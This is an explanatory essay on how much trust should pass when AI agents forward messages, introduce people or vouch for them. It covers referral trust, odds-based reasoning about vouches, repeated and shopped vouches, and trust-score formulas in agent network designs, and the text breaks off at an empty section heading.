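# Transitive trust when AI agents forward, introduce and vouch for others

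## What is asked of an agent that forwards, introduces or vouches?

Transitive trust is trust in a stranger that comes from trusting someone who trusts the stranger. A firm relies on it when it hires on a reference, as does a patient who sees the specialist her doctor named. AI agents are programs that handle correspondence, purchases and other tasks for a person or an organisation. Strangers now ask them to pass on a message, arrange a contact or say that someone is reliable, and other agents bring them messages, contacts and assurances in turn. Each request relies on some of the trust that others place in the agent. A dishonest stranger can abuse that trust, but an agent that turns everyone away denies honest strangers a hearing, so it matters how much trust an introduction should confer.

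Suppose Ben's agent is looking for a bookkeeper for him, and a bookkeeper's agent learns of this. It has no connection with Ben's agent, but it has dealt with the agent of Ana, whom Ben knows, so it asks Ana's agent for an introduction. Ana's agent is the introducer, the party that receives the request. The bookkeeper is the subject, the third party whose standing is in question. Ben's agent is the recipient, which must decide how far to rely on the subject. Each agent acts for a principal, which is a person or organisation. The principals here are Ana, Ben and the bookkeeper.

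The legal scholar Deborah DeMott (2003) gives the formal definition of agency as a fiduciary relationship that arises when one person, the principal, agrees to have another act on their behalf. Software fits awkwardly into a definition written for two people, but a principal may still be responsible for what its software tells people. *Principals* (Andrew D’Souza, 2026) describes the case of a man who asked the AI support agent on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022. The agent told him to book at full price and claim the discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada refused the claim and argued before a tribunal that it was not responsible for its agent's statements, but the tribunal ordered it to pay.

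D'Souza concludes that people trust whoever an agent represents, not the agent itself, and that a perfectly loyal agent deserves exactly as much trust as its principal. This seems only partly right for introductions. If Ana's agent recommends the bookkeeper to Ben and the books turn out a mess, Ben will complain to Ana. But loyalty to Ana does not help her agent tell a good bookkeeper from a bad one, so Ben could trust Ana completely and still doubt an agent that recommends anyone who asks.

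### One request, three answers

The bookkeeper's agent asked for "an introduction", and Ana's agent can meet that request in three ways. It can forward the subject's message without endorsing it. It can introduce the subject to the recipient by putting them in touch, which implies that the contact is worth having. Or it can vouch for the subject by stating that the subject is who it says it is, is reliable, or has authority to act.

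| | What Ana's agent might write | What Ben's agent may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | "A bookkeeper's agent asked me to pass this on. Its message follows, unchanged." | The message reached Ana's agent, which let it through. Every claim in it is still the bookkeeper's own. |
| Introduce | "You are looking for a bookkeeper, and this one is taking clients. You are both on this thread." | Ana's agent saw a match between Ben's need and the bookkeeper's offer. It may have checked nothing else. |
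| Vouch | "This bookkeeper has done Ana's accounts since 2023 and has filed every return on time." | Ana's agent asserts particular facts, and Ana's name stands behind them. |

Writers disagree about whether an introduction, the middle row, is also a vouch. *Aries RFC 0028* (Hardman, Curren and colleagues, 2019) proposes a protocol by which one program can introduce two others. It counts an introduction as complete once both sides have the opportunity for a relationship, whatever they then do with it. *How Silicon Valley Knows Its People* (Torenberg, Anu and Booth, 2026) lists an introduction as one form of vouch, alongside a tweet, an invitation and an early investment. Its writers have a commercial interest in vouching, since the essay accompanied the venture firm a16z's launch of a product named Cosign, but they describe a habit that many investors would recognise. Ana's agent could therefore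 mean only "here is an opportunity" and Ben's agent could take it as "Ana's side thinks well of this person", without either making an obvious mistake.

### Identity, reliability and authority

Even a plain vouch can be misunderstood, because it can be about identity ("This is the bookkeeper's real agent"), reliability ("The bookkeeper keeps accurate accounts") or authority ("This agent may agree a fee on the bookkeeper's behalf"). Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. An impostor can use an excellent bookkeeper's name, a bookkeeper with valid credentials can be careless, and the real agent of a careful bookkeeper may have no permission to sign anything.

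Hardman and colleagues touch on the first of these in a placeholder for a section on transferring trust, which they never wrote. It contains one example, in which Delta Airlines introduces a traveller to Heathrow Airport and the traveller trusts Delta's word that the other party really is Heathrow. The introduction is useful for confirming identity, but it doesn't show how Heathrow treats luggage.

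The three claims also require different knowledge. Ana's agent can support a claim about identity with a cryptographic key that it has seen the bookkeeper's agent use before. To vouch for reliability, it needs experience of similar work, either Ana's as a client or that of someone it has reason to believe. Three years of household accounts are little evidence of how well the bookkeeper would handle a company payroll. Only the bookkeeper can grant authority, so Ana's agent would be guessing if it vouched for what the bookkeeper has permitted without having seen proof from the bookkeeper.

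### Functional and referral trust

Before Ben's agent can use a vouch, it must judge Ana's agent as much as the bookkeeper. *Subjective logic*, a method of calculating with uncertain opinions, separates two kinds of trust. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) describes functional trust as an opinion about a party's ability to perform a specific function, and referral trust as an opinion about its ability to recommend others. Ben wants functional trust in the bookkeeper, and to get it through Ana's agent, his agent needs referral trust in Ana's agent.

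Functional trust in Ana's agent is not a substitute for referral trust. Ben's agent may have arranged fifty meetings with Ana's agent without seeing it get a time wrong, but that record shows only that it is good at scheduling, not that it can assess a bookkeeper. Referral trust also requires honesty as well as skill, because an introducer that judges well but misreports its judgement is as useless to Ben as one that cannot judge.

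In the same paper, a longer chain is valid if its last link is functional trust and every earlier link is referral trust. Suppose Ana has never used the bookkeeper and her agent relies on the word of Carlos's agent. Ben's agent must then trust Ana's agent as a judge of recommenders, Ana's agent must trust Carlos's agent as a judge of bookkeepers, and Carlos's agent must trust the bookkeeper to keep books. If Ana's agent trusts Carlos's only because Carlos is a fine plumber, the chain is invalid, though it may look valid to Ben. The rule determines which chains are valid but not how strong the resulting trust should be. The paper states that the rule assumes referral trust passes from one party to the next.

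Jøsang, Marsh and Pope, in *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation*, describe a familiar pattern: Alice trusts Bob, Bob trusts Claire, and Alice therefore comes to trust Claire. They point out that this assumes Bob recommends Claire to Alice. His good opinion of Claire is not enough if he keeps it to himself. A forward contains no recommendation, so on this account it adds no link to a chain of trust, however highly the recipient regards the agent that forwarded it. A vouch for reliability does add a link. A bare introduction falls somewhere in between, so it matters a great deal how the recipient interprets it.

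### Credibility laundering

Credibility laundering is gaining unearned trust by having a trusted party repeat or endorse a claim. If the bookkeeper's agent wrote directly to Ben's agent, Ben's agent would treat the message with caution because it doesn't know the sender. But if Ana's agent, which it does know, forwards the same message, Ben's agent will be less cautious if it checks only who delivered the message and not who wrote it.

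This can work without anyone lying to Ana's agent about their own role, and without Ana's agent lying to Ben's. The recipient only has to mistake a forward for an introduction, an introduction for a vouch, or a vouch for identity for a vouch for reliability. The introducer can also cause the mistake by shortening a message. If Ana's agent shortens "The bookkeeper's agent writes that the bookkeeper has forty clients" to "The bookkeeper has forty clients", it turns a report into its own statement, and Ben's agent can no longer see that the only evidence is the bookkeeper's own word.

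Introducers put their own credibility at risk when they introduce someone. In African Tech Roundup's *Self-driving VC*, a columnist describes introducing a West African founder to a WhatsApp group of investors and hearing nothing back. The columnist thinks the group had tired of introductions from people who made them too freely. This is one anecdote and a guess at its cause, but it is plausible that recipients who get many poor introductions stop answering the good ones too, and that this founder, whom the columnist thought impressive, lost out as a result.

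### Introductions that agents already make

The same column was mainly about Boardy, an AI service that D'Souza created. People call or message it to describe what they are working on, and it searches its network for someone who fits. According to Boardy's *Warm intros to investors, customers, talent and jobs*, the service connects two people only once both have agreed. By mid-November 2026, by the company's own count, Boardy had spoken to over 286,000 people and made more than 336,768 introductions, regardless of what came of them. The site also quotes praise from users, including one who credits Boardy with two closed deals in a week, but the company chose which users to quote.

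Boardy's method is better suited to introducing people than to vouching for them. In a conversation, the service learns mostly what each person chooses to tell it. That is enough to match someone who needs a bookkeeper with someone who is one, but it is weak evidence that the bookkeeper is any good. A recipient also has to ask whose judgement is behind the match. African Tech Roundup reports that D’Souza seeded the network with his own contacts in Toronto and San Francisco, and suspects that people steer the system more than Boardy's makers admit in their marketing. If so, referral trust in Boardy is trust in a matching program and, to some unknown degree, in the people who run it.

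Boardy is a single service between two people, while Cisco's Outshift unit tried something closer to the case of Ana and Ben, in which every participant brings an agent. Its virtual conference on 27 October 2026 offered attendees a pass for AI agents that followed sessions and talked with other attendees' agents inside a closed test environment. *Your next conference ticket may include an AI entourage* (Ferrazzi and Smith, 2026) reports Outshift's figures: more than 1,500 registrations, 531 live attendees from 316 companies, and 474 people who activated an agent pass. The agents started 17,094 discussions and exchanged over 35,000 messages. That averages about 36 discussions per pass and two messages per discussion, so the average discussion was little more than a remark and a reply.

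One of the longer exchanges was about identity and authority. An agent for an attendee named Mike argued that agents should have verified identities before they deal with other organisations. The agent of another attendee, Bill, objected that a verified agent could still give away a secret, such as the price its company would pay. A third, acting for Paul, added that agents need agreed terms before they act on their own. Ferrazzi and Smith observe that the three people now had a reason to talk. Drawing on the trial, they propose that agents at future conferences could search the whole crowd and suggest a few people worth meeting. Outshift's numbers measure how much the agents talked but do not show that anyone met a useful contact through them.

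*Live Scenario*, part of the documentation for a small prototype called hermes-introducer, describes a test run on 4 April 2026 with three agents. Alice's agent already knew the other two, and the summaries it had compiled from earlier conversations showed that Bob, who was building a cryptocurrency lending service, needed a security audit and that Carol did such audits. It suggested an introduction, and Alice agreed. The agent then opened an encrypted chat room, invited Bob's and Carol's agents, and posted a description of each party. Both agents joined automatically, so only Alice approved the introduction beforehand. Bob's agent asked about an audit, and Carol's agent quoted a fee of $15,000 to $25,000.

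That short run involved all three kinds of claim. Alice's agent introduced Carol as a specialist in this kind of audit, a claim about reliability that it took from its own summary and that no step of the run checked. Carol had told her agent what fee to quote, but nothing in the introduction would have shown Bob's agent that she had. On identity, *Trust Model*, another page of the documentation, explains that the prototype accepts every device without verifying its keys, a simplification the developers mean to remove. Some wording also changed between agents. Carol's agent reported that it had proposed a two-week timeline, but Bob's agent told Bob one to two weeks.

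The prototype records who introduced whom, when and why, in a web of links that its developers liken to PGP, the encryption system whose users sign one another's keys. They plan to add a fingerprint to each entry, a short code that identifies the subject's key. A sample entry for Carol contains a fingerprint and the remark that she "did our security audit last quarter". The fingerprint supports her identity and the remark supports her reliability, but the record has no field for what her agent is allowed to agree to. All of this feeds a single trust score, which would rise when independent introducers supply matching fingerprints, even though a match is good evidence only that they mean the same Carol, not that she does good audits.

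*User Journeys*, a set of design scenarios for the same project, does distinguish between functional and referral trust. Users rate introducers separately from the people introduced, and in one scenario a user's agent silently drops an invitation from an introducer the user has never rated. In another, an introducer's reputation rises from 0.80 to 0.82 after an introduction leads to three messages and a follow-up. This is a weak test of the introduction, because a skilled fraudster can also keep a conversation going.

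The prototype currently treats all introductions equally. *Trust Model* lists as open questions whether an agent should trust someone less when it knows them only second-hand, whether agents should disclose the chain through which they know a person, and what Carol should do when Alice calls Bob trustworthy but Dave calls him unreliable. In the sample record, Carol has two introducers and a trust score of 0.85, but there is no formula for how much each introducer contributed to the score.

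## How much should one vouch change the recipient's mind?

The simplest rule for Ben's agent would be to adopt whatever trust Ana's agent has. If Ben's agent trusts Ana's, and Ana's agent trusts the bookkeeper, then Ben's agent trusts the bookkeeper too. Mathematicians call such a relation transitive. "Taller than" is transitive, because if Ana is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than the bookkeeper, Ana is taller than the bookkeeper, but "friend of" is not, because two of Ana's friends may never have met.

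*Why isn't trust transitive?* (Christianson and Harbison, 1997) objects to security designs that treat trust as transitive. Such designs let one party add to the list of those another party trusts without that party's consent, and sometimes without its knowledge. If Ben's agent decided to trust one agent, it would also trust all of that agent's trusted contacts, and all of theirs.

### The case against transitivity

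Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, sets out the argument more fully. Suppose Alice believes Rob is an attacker, but Bob decides to trust him. If trust is transitive and Alice trusts Bob, she now trusts Rob too, and she may not find out until it is too late, because people and companies often keep quiet about whom they trust. Christianson describes the same problem among certification authorities, which confirm which cryptographic key belongs to whom. Where these authorities form a tree, a client that wants a stranger's key may have to go through three of them, up one branch and down another, though it chose to trust only the first. He argues that clients end up having to trust the whole tree.

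This makes transitive trust dangerous, but it doesn't show that trust isn't transitive. Reliance passes along a chain. If Ben relies on Ana to find him a bookkeeper and Ana relies on Carlos, then Ben relies on Carlos, whether or not he has heard of him. To show that trust differs, Christianson gives the example of a man who honestly recommends his mechanic. He has good reason to trust her, because she has always done excellent work for him. But she does it because she would like to go out with him, and the friend who takes his advice gets a worse deal.

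Christianson also tries to prove that trust is transitive, to see where the proof fails. In his model, Alice trusts Bob on a subject if she believes what he says about it. She can do so if she thinks he is honest (he believes what he says) and competent (what he believes is right). Now Carol tells Alice something. Alice knows that Bob trusts Carol, so she reasons that he would believe it if he knew Carol had said it. Since Bob is competent, Alice concludes that she should believe it too. The proof never uses Bob's honesty, so it would work just as well if he were a liar. It wrongly assumes that Carol's words mean the same to Bob as they do to Alice.

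His counterexample, adapted from earlier work with Harbison, shows how the meaning can differ. Carol holds the backup copy of Bob's cryptographic key. While Bob is offline, Carol faces a fatal loss of power and must either broadcast the key, so that Bob can still get it, or destroy it, so that nobody else can. Bob's security policy determines which she should do, but Alice has never seen it. Carol asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain string of characters. Alice takes this literally, but Bob knows it means that Carol has destroyed the key. Bob was right to trust Carol and has told Alice nothing false, but Alice would be wrong to believe what Carol told her.

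References can mean different things to different readers, even though few contain a secret code. If Carlos tells Ana that a bookkeeper is "perfectly adequate", Ana may know him well enough to take it as a warning, but Ben's agent would probably take the same words as mild praise.

### When trust can pass from one party to the next

These arguments show that trust doesn't always pass on, but it may sometimes. *A Distributed Trust Model* (Abdul-Rahman and Hailes, 1997) calls trust conditionally transitive. In this model, the go-between must recommend the stranger, the recipient must trust the go-between as a recommender, and the recipient may still trust the stranger less than the go-between does. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (Song and Barber, 2026) still describes trust as transitive, "albeit with some reduction". It also says that trust depends on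 context and domain, so it can't pass safely from one domain to another.

*Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) gives two conditions for transitive trust. The first, which also applied to the chain of Ana's and Carlos's agents, is that every link but the last must be referral trust and the last must be functional trust. The second is that the purpose must match throughout. In Jøsang's example, Alice trusts Bob as a babysitter and Bob trusts Eric as a mechanic, which gives Alice no reason to leave either her child or her car with Eric. The last link may be narrower than the earlier ones but not wider. If Alice trusts Bob to judge mechanics in general, she can rely on him to recommend someone to change a wheel, but if she trusts him only about wheels, she can't rely on his recommendation for engine work.

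Christianson's mechanic seems to meet all these conditions. The friend trusted the man to recommend a garage, the man trusted the mechanic to service cars, and the purpose stayed the same. The conditions would exclude this chain if the man trusted her only with his own car, but he had no way of knowing that this made a difference. Jøsang's conditions therefore rule out many bad chains but don't guarantee that the rest are good.

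### Agents that rate each other's referrals

An agent that separates referral trust from functional trust needs a way to learn each. *Searching Social Networks* (Yu and Singh, 2003) describes a system in which agents look for experts by asking one another. An agent that can't answer a question may refer the asker to another agent. Every agent rates each of its acquaintances on "expertise", the quality of its own answers, and "sociability", the quality of its referrals.

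The user rates each answer. The user's agent then adjusts the expertise rating of whoever answered and the sociability rating of everyone whose referrals led there. The agent that made the final referral gets the full credit or blame, the one before it gets half as much, and so on back along the chain. Ratings rise slowly and fall quickly, so agents are cautious with one another. If no answer comes, no one's rating falls.

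Yu and Singh tried the method on a simulated network of 4,933 AI scientists, built from conference papers by linking co-authors and adding random links for other acquaintances. Only 287 of the scientists counted as experts, and adaptive referrals improved the agents' search for these experts. In earlier simulations, giving some weight to sociability improved the system, but giving it too much weight and expertise too little did not help.

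Yolum and Singh (2005), in *Engineering Self-Organizing Referral Networks for Trustworthy Service Selection*, simulated 400 agents, with between 5% and 25% providing services and the rest as customers. Each agent could keep only a few others as neighbours to ask first, and could replace them as it learned. Either extreme in choosing neighbours caused problems. When customers kept only the best providers, and there were enough providers to fill every place, customers lost touch with one another and could no longer exchange referrals. When they kept only the best referrers, they linked up with other customers, and the network could split into pieces that left some providers out of reach.

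The simulations also tested how selective agents should be with referrals. Agents that referred every neighbour to every asker still found good answers, but they were cut off from many other useful providers. Very selective agents gave so few referrals that askers often found nobody. Moderate selectivity worked better. The policies that Yolum and Singh compared differed only in how selective the agents were, not in how honest, so the results are better evidence about how to find a competent stranger than about how to avoid a dishonest one.

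### The odds rule

Ratings like these can help an agent choose whom to ask, but Ben's agent still has to decide what a particular vouch is worth. Probability theory offers a direct way to do this. It needs an estimate of how likely the subject was to be reliable before anyone vouched (the prior), and estimates of how often the introducer vouches for reliable subjects and for unreliable ones. The rule is easiest to state in odds, where a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1 and an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1:

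posterior odds = prior odds × P(vouch | reliable) / P(vouch | unreliable)

The posterior odds are the odds after the vouch. P(vouch | reliable) is the probability that the introducer vouches for a reliable subject, and P(vouch | unreliable) is the probability that the introducer vouches for an unreliable one. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence.

Suppose 200 bookkeepers ask Ana's agent to vouch for them, and half are unreliable. Ana's agent vouches for 80% of the reliable bookkeepers and 20% of the unreliable ones, or 80 reliable bookkeepers and 20 unreliable ones. If Ben's agent hears that Ana's agent has vouched for a bookkeeper, the chance that the bookkeeper is reliable rises from 50% to 80%. The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 20%, or 4, which turns odds of 1 to 1 into 4 to 1. If Ben's agent learned instead that Ana's agent had declined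 to vouch, the chance would fall to 20%.

The table shows how much a vouch from other introducers would be worth, again starting from 50%.

| Vouches for this share of reliable subjects | Vouches for this share of unreliable subjects | Likelihood ratio | Chance of reliability after a vouch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 20 | 95% |
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 52% |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |

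The introducer in the top row turns away most of the good bookkeepers who ask, but its vouch is the strongest in the table because it almost never vouches for a bad one. The introducer in the bottom row vouches for everybody, so its vouch gives the recipient no information, even if it sincerely thinks well of everyone it meets. Online ratings can come close to this. *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* describes eBay ratings as almost always positive and cites a finding that buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were highly correlated, which suggests that users returned favours and retaliated.

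A vouch can even count against a subject. If an introducer vouched for 20% of reliable subjects and 80% of unreliable ones, perhaps because the unreliable ones paid it, its vouch would lower the chance that a subject is reliable from 50% to 20%. In principle, Ben's agent could still use such an introducer by preferring the people it turned down. Jøsang considers a similar case, in which Alice distrusts Bob and so counts his distrust of Eric in Eric's favour. He warns that such reasoning quickly becomes complex, because it can involve several levels of deception. A dishonest introducer that knew how Ben's agent reasoned could change what it said.

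The prior matters as much as the introducer. If only 10% of those who ask are reliable, the same vouch from Ana's agent raises the chance that the bookkeeper is reliable to 31%. The prior should describe the people who ask this introducer for a vouch. They may be worse than bookkeepers in general, since good bookkeepers with plenty of clients may not need to ask.

For the same reason, an introducer's track record can mislead. Suppose 80% of the bookkeepers that Ana's agent vouched for turned out well. It may have picked them carefully from a mixed group, as in the example, or it may have vouched for everyone in a group that was already 80% reliable. Ben's agent would see the same record either way. The difference appears only when the group changes, for example because dishonest bookkeepers learn that Ana's agent is easy to persuade. A careful introducer would then still offer some protection,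 while one that vouches for everyone would offer none. The sociability ratings of Yu and Singh have this weakness too, because they reward referrals that lead to good answers without recording whom an agent declined to refer.

The odds rule also explains why Jøsang's conditions matter. If Ana's agent knows about plumbing but not bookkeeping, it will vouch for good and bad bookkeepers at about the same rate, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and almost no trust should pass. In the garage example, the mechanic liked the man and would have treated him well whether or not she treated other customers well, so his good experience was weak evidence of how she would treat his friend, however honestly he reported it. We can use the conditions to identify chains in which the ratio is likely to be near 1, but not to calculate the ratio.

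In practice nobody knows these numbers exactly. Song and Barber note that Bayesian trust models, which update a probability in this way, work well with sparse or noisy data but need a prior. Ben's agent might have seen Ana's agent vouch for five people but have little idea how many it refused. The rule is still useful with rough numbers, because it makes the agent consider how often this introducer vouches for people it shouldn't.

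What Ben's agent should do with a probability of 80% also depends on what is at stake. Jøsang distinguishes between trust as an estimate of reliability and trust as a decision to depend on something. A person who refuses to climb down a worn rope in a fire drill may use the same rope to escape a real fire, without thinking it any stronger. An 80% chance might be enough for a first phone call with the bookkeeper but far too low for giving out Ben's bank password.

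### Why repeating a vouch adds no evidence

Ben's agent might be more confident in the bookkeeper after hearing of him from two agents than from one. Jøsang and Bhuiyan's *Optimal Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic* gives the example of Alice, who asks Claire for a second opinion after Bob recommends a mechanic. If both recommend him, Alice has more reason to trust him. By the odds rule, two introducers like Ana's agent who judged independently would raise the chance from 50% to 94%, because their ratios multiply and 4 × 4 gives odds of 16 to 1.

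But suppose the second agent makes no judgement of its own and repeats every vouch that Ana's agent gives. It would repeat a vouch for an unreliable bookkeeper just as surely as for a reliable one. So once Ben's agent has heard from Ana's agent, the repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the chance that the bookkeeper is reliable stays at 80%, however many times the vouch is repeated. An agent that mistook the repetition for an independent opinion would raise its estimate to 94% without having learned anything more about the bookkeeper.

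Repetition can also lose information. Suppose the second agent is a little careless and also endorses 10% of the bookkeepers that Ana's agent turned down. Of the 100 reliable bookkeepers, it endorses the 80 that Ana's agent vouched for and 2 of the other 20. Of the 100 unreliable ones, it endorses the 20 that Ana's agent vouched for and 8 of the other 80. That makes 110 endorsements, 82 of them for reliable bookkeepers. If Ben's agent hears only from the second agent, the chance that an endorsed bookkeeper is reliable is therefore about 75%, down from 80%. A third agent that repeated the second's endorsements with the same carelessness would lower it to about 70%, and a long enough chain would bring it back to almost 50%.

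If the second agent only forgot to pass on some vouches at random, those it did pass on would still be worth 80%, because forgetting would remove the same share of reliable and unreliable bookkeepers. A forwarded vouch loses value when the second agent reports endorsements that Ana's agent never gave. In either case, the second agent's statement depends on the bookkeeper only through what Ana's agent said, so it can't contain any information about the bookkeeper that Ana's agent didn't supply. This is an example of the data processing inequality. To add evidence, the second agent has to do something that would turn out differently for a good and a bad bookkeeper, such as checking a tax return or calling a former client.

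Jøsang and colleagues give an everyday example in which the repetition is harder to see. Alice asks several friends whether tomorrow will be sunny, and they all say yes. If they all heard the same forecast, she could have asked just one of them, and counting each answer separately would make her more confident without good reason. Jøsang and colleagues suggest adding two witnesses' observations if they saw different events and averaging them if they saw the same ones. If the observations partly overlap, the shared ones should count once. They concede that it is hard to tell which opinions depend on one another. The same difficulty would arise with two agents that had both checked the bookkeeper's website, even if they had never communicated.

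One remedy, which Jøsang requires, is for introducers to base each referral on first-hand experience, or at least on an opinion from which they have removed everything they heard second-hand. If Claire recommends a mechanic to Bob, Jøsang thinks it is better for Bob to pass her recommendation to Alice unaltered than to form his own view from it and recommend that. Alice can then see that there is only one opinion, Claire's. Methods that calculate trust scores over a whole network have to solve the same problem for many overlapping chains at once.

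### Who chose the introducer?

The figure of 80% also assumes that the bookkeeper asked only Ana's agent. Suppose instead that the bookkeeper can ask five introducers, who judge independently and as well as Ana's agent does. Ben's agent requires one vouch, so the bookkeeper shows it one vouch and doesn't mention the other attempts.

A reliable bookkeeper is almost certain to get at least one vouch. Each introducer turns it down with probability 0.2, so all five do so with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Each introducer turns down an unreliable bookkeeper with probability 0.8, so all five do so with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and it gets at least one vouch 67% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a single displayed vouch is therefore 99.97% divided by 67%, or about 1.5, and the chance that the bookkeeper is reliable is only about 60%. This is true even though each introducer is as careful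 as before and the one that vouched was truthful about its own judgement. With ten introducers to ask, the chance falls to 53%, and with twenty it is barely above 50%.

A displayed vouch may be even weaker evidence than that, since a reliable bookkeeper who gets a vouch at the first attempt or has other clients may not bother to ask more introducers. If reliable bookkeepers ask one introducer and unreliable ones ask five, a displayed vouch raises the chance that a bookkeeper is reliable to just 54%.

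The calculation assumes that the introducers' mistakes are independent. If all five relied on the same document, they would all accept it or all reject it, and the bookkeeper would gain nothing by asking five instead of one. One displayed vouch would still be worth 80%, but five would be worth no more. Similarity between introducers therefore makes it harder to shop for a favorable vouch, but it also makes a second opinion less useful. AI agents that run the same underlying model may share mistakes in this way.

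Ben's agent should therefore ask how the bookkeeper came to approach Ana's agent. If Ben's agent itself chose to ask Ana's agent for an opinion, the bookkeeper had no chance to select a favourable answer, and the vouch is worth the full 80%. The same is true if Ana is the only person who knows both Ben and the bookkeeper, because there was nobody else to ask. If the bookkeeper has hundreds of contacts in common with Ben, a vouch from one of them means little.

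Ben's agent could also ask the bookkeeper how many introducers it tried. An honest answer would be very informative, since one vouch and four known refusals would put the chance that the bookkeeper is reliable below 2%. But a bookkeeper with four refusals has good reason not to mention them, and the introducers that refused may never learn that Ben's agent was interested.

Asking for more vouches is easier. If the bookkeeper can still approach five independent introducers but Ben's agent requires two vouches, a bookkeeper who obtains them has about a 79% chance of being reliable, almost the same as with one vouch from an introducer that Ben's agent chose itself. With three vouches, the chance is 94%. Most reliable bookkeepers (94%) could still obtain three, but only about 6% of unreliable ones could. This protection would disappear if the bookkeeper could approach fifty introducers instead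 of five, or if one introducer's vouch persuaded the others to give theirs.

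## How do trust scores handle chains of introductions?

The odds rule requires knowing how often each introducer vouches for reliable subjects and how often it vouches for unreliable ones. If the bookkeeper is four introductions away, Ben's agent won't know these rates for most of the agents in between. Designers of agent networks therefore use a cruder method, in which each agent gives the agents it knows a number, usually between 0 and 1, and a formula turns these numbers into a score for a stranger. The designers have to decide how fast trust shrinks along a chain and how to combine several chains to the same stranger, which causes most of the trouble.

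### Multiplying along a chain

The usual rule for a single chain is to multiply the scores. If Ben's agent trusts Ana's agent at 0.9 and Ana's agent trusts the bookkeeper at 0.9, the bookkeeper scores 0.81. If the two links fail independently, 0.81 is the probability that both hold. It understates the probability that the bookkeeper is reliable, because it leaves out the chance that the bookkeeper is good even though Ana's agent is a poor judge.

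Two strangers usually have more than one chain between them. The simplest approach is to use only the chain that gives the highest score, but Richters and Peixoto (2010), in *Trust transitivity in social networks*, give an example of how this favors the person being scored. Alice trusts Dave completely, Dave trusts Chuck at 0.9 and Chuck trusts Bob at 0.6, so multiplying along the chain gives Bob 0.54. But Alice also trusts Chuck directly, at only 0.3, and that shorter chain gives Bob 0.18. Richters and Peixoto see no reason to prefer either figure, but the highest-score rule always picks 0.54.

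Averaging over every chain has the opposite problem. In a large network where everyone knows everyone, long, weak chains vastly outnumber short ones and pull the average towards zero. Richters and Peixoto compromise by using only the opinions of those who have dealt with the subject directly and weighting each opinion by the best chain that leads to it, which gives Bob a score of about 0.4.

### How far can trust spread?

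Multiplying the scores of the links in a chain tends to give longer chains lower trust scores. In a large random network, the length of the typical chain between two strangers grows with the logarithm of the number of agents. If each agent has ten contacts, Richters and Peixoto's formula gives about five steps in a network of a million agents and eight in a network of a billion. If every link scores 0.9, the chain's score is 0.59 after five steps and 0.43 after eight.

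Richters and Peixoto show that as a trust network grows without limit while each agent's number of contacts stays the same, the average trust between strangers falls to zero unless some links carry "absolute trust", a value of exactly 1. In the simplest kind of random network, the share of such links must exceed one divided by the average number of contacts, or 10% if agents average ten contacts. The links of absolute trust form only small, separate clusters until their share passes this threshold, when many of them join into one cluster that spans much of the network and lets trust cross it without loss.

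The threshold matters less in practice than it may seem, because chains lengthen slowly as a network grows. Average trust was still above zero in simulated networks of a million agents with no absolute trust. Absolute trust itself is a more serious worry in a real network. An agent that trusts an introducer at 1 accepts its judgements without discount, which is how Christianson's Alice came to trust an attacker. Mistakes would then spread through the network as easily as good recommendations.

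### A discount for every step

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *NostrAgent*, give up on reaching distant strangers. In their design, agents publish signed attestations through Nostr, a network of relay servers that store and pass on messages. Each attestation names another agent, a capability and a confidence from 0 to 1, which becomes the weight of a link. To score a stranger, an agent searches outwards from trust roots that its operator has chosen, going at most four steps. It multiplies the weights along each path, halves the result for every step, ignores any path worth less than 0.01, and combines the rest:

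trust = 1 − the product over all paths of (1 − d^length × the product of the path's weights)

Here d is the discount per step, 0.5 by default, and length is the number of steps. Engineers call this kind of formula a noisy-OR. It treats each path as a separate chance to establish trust and gives the probability that at least one succeeds.

If the search starts from Ben's agent, a two-step path through Ana's agent with both weights at 0.9 scores 0.5² × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.20. If two more introducers supply equally good paths, the combined score rises to 1 − (1 − 0.2025)³, or 0.49. A path of four perfect links scores only 0.06. If each agent has ten contacts, four steps reach at most about 11,000 agents, roughly 1% of a network of a million.

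The four-step limit also saves time, since the number of paths multiplies with each step. Even with the limit, a single query took 2.4 seconds in a test network of 500 agents. Larsen and Moghaddam also justify the discount of 0.5 by its effect on search time. They don't measure how much less reliable a recommendation becomes with each step, so they give no evidence that halving is the right penalty.

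If all three introducers relied on the same testimonial, the rise from 0.20 to 0.49 is spurious. The formula can't detect this because the three paths have no link in common. Nothing can offset the error either, because Larsen and Moghaddam allow only positive attestations, so that nobody can use them to smear a rival. If an introducer examined the bookkeeper and declined to vouch, the score would not change.

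### Keeping uncertainty separate from distrust

A score of 0.20 is also ambiguous, because Ben's agent might have heard bad things about the bookkeeper or hardly anything at all. Jøsang's subjective logic avoids this ambiguity by replacing the single number with three, which Song and Barber list as belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The three add up to 1.

Suppose Ana's agent has an opinion of the bookkeeper with belief 0.7, disbelief 0.1 and uncertainty 0.2. Ben's agent has belief 0.8 in Ana's agent as a referrer, with uncertainty 0.2. Under Jøsang's standard discounting rule, Ben's agent multiplies the belief and disbelief it receives by its own belief in the referrer, and the rest becomes uncertainty. Ben's agent then has an opinion of the bookkeeper with belief 0.56, disbelief 0.08 and uncertainty 0.36.

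If Ben's agent thought that Ana's agent was probably a liar, with belief 0.1 and disbelief 0.9, the result would be belief 0.07, disbelief 0.01 and uncertainty 0.92. Ben's agent would know almost nothing about the bookkeeper, but it wouldn't distrust the bookkeeper because of the introducer's bad reputation. The probability for an opinion is its belief plus its uncertainty multiplied by the base rate, which is the proportion of reliable bookkeepers in general. The first opinion gives a probability of 74% with a base rate of 50%, and 60% with a base rate of 10%. The base rate has the same role as the prior in the odds rule, and NostrAgent's formula includes neither.

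Agreement between introducers also works differently. When a second, independent introducer leads to the same opinion, the combined belief is 0.68, the disbelief 0.10 and the uncertainty 0.22. Belief and disbelief keep their ratio of seven to one, so bad reports accumulate along with good ones. If both introducers relied on the same observations, averaging their opinions would leave the opinion unchanged, but Ben's agent would first have to know that the observations were shared.

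### One mistaken vouch and twenty fake identities

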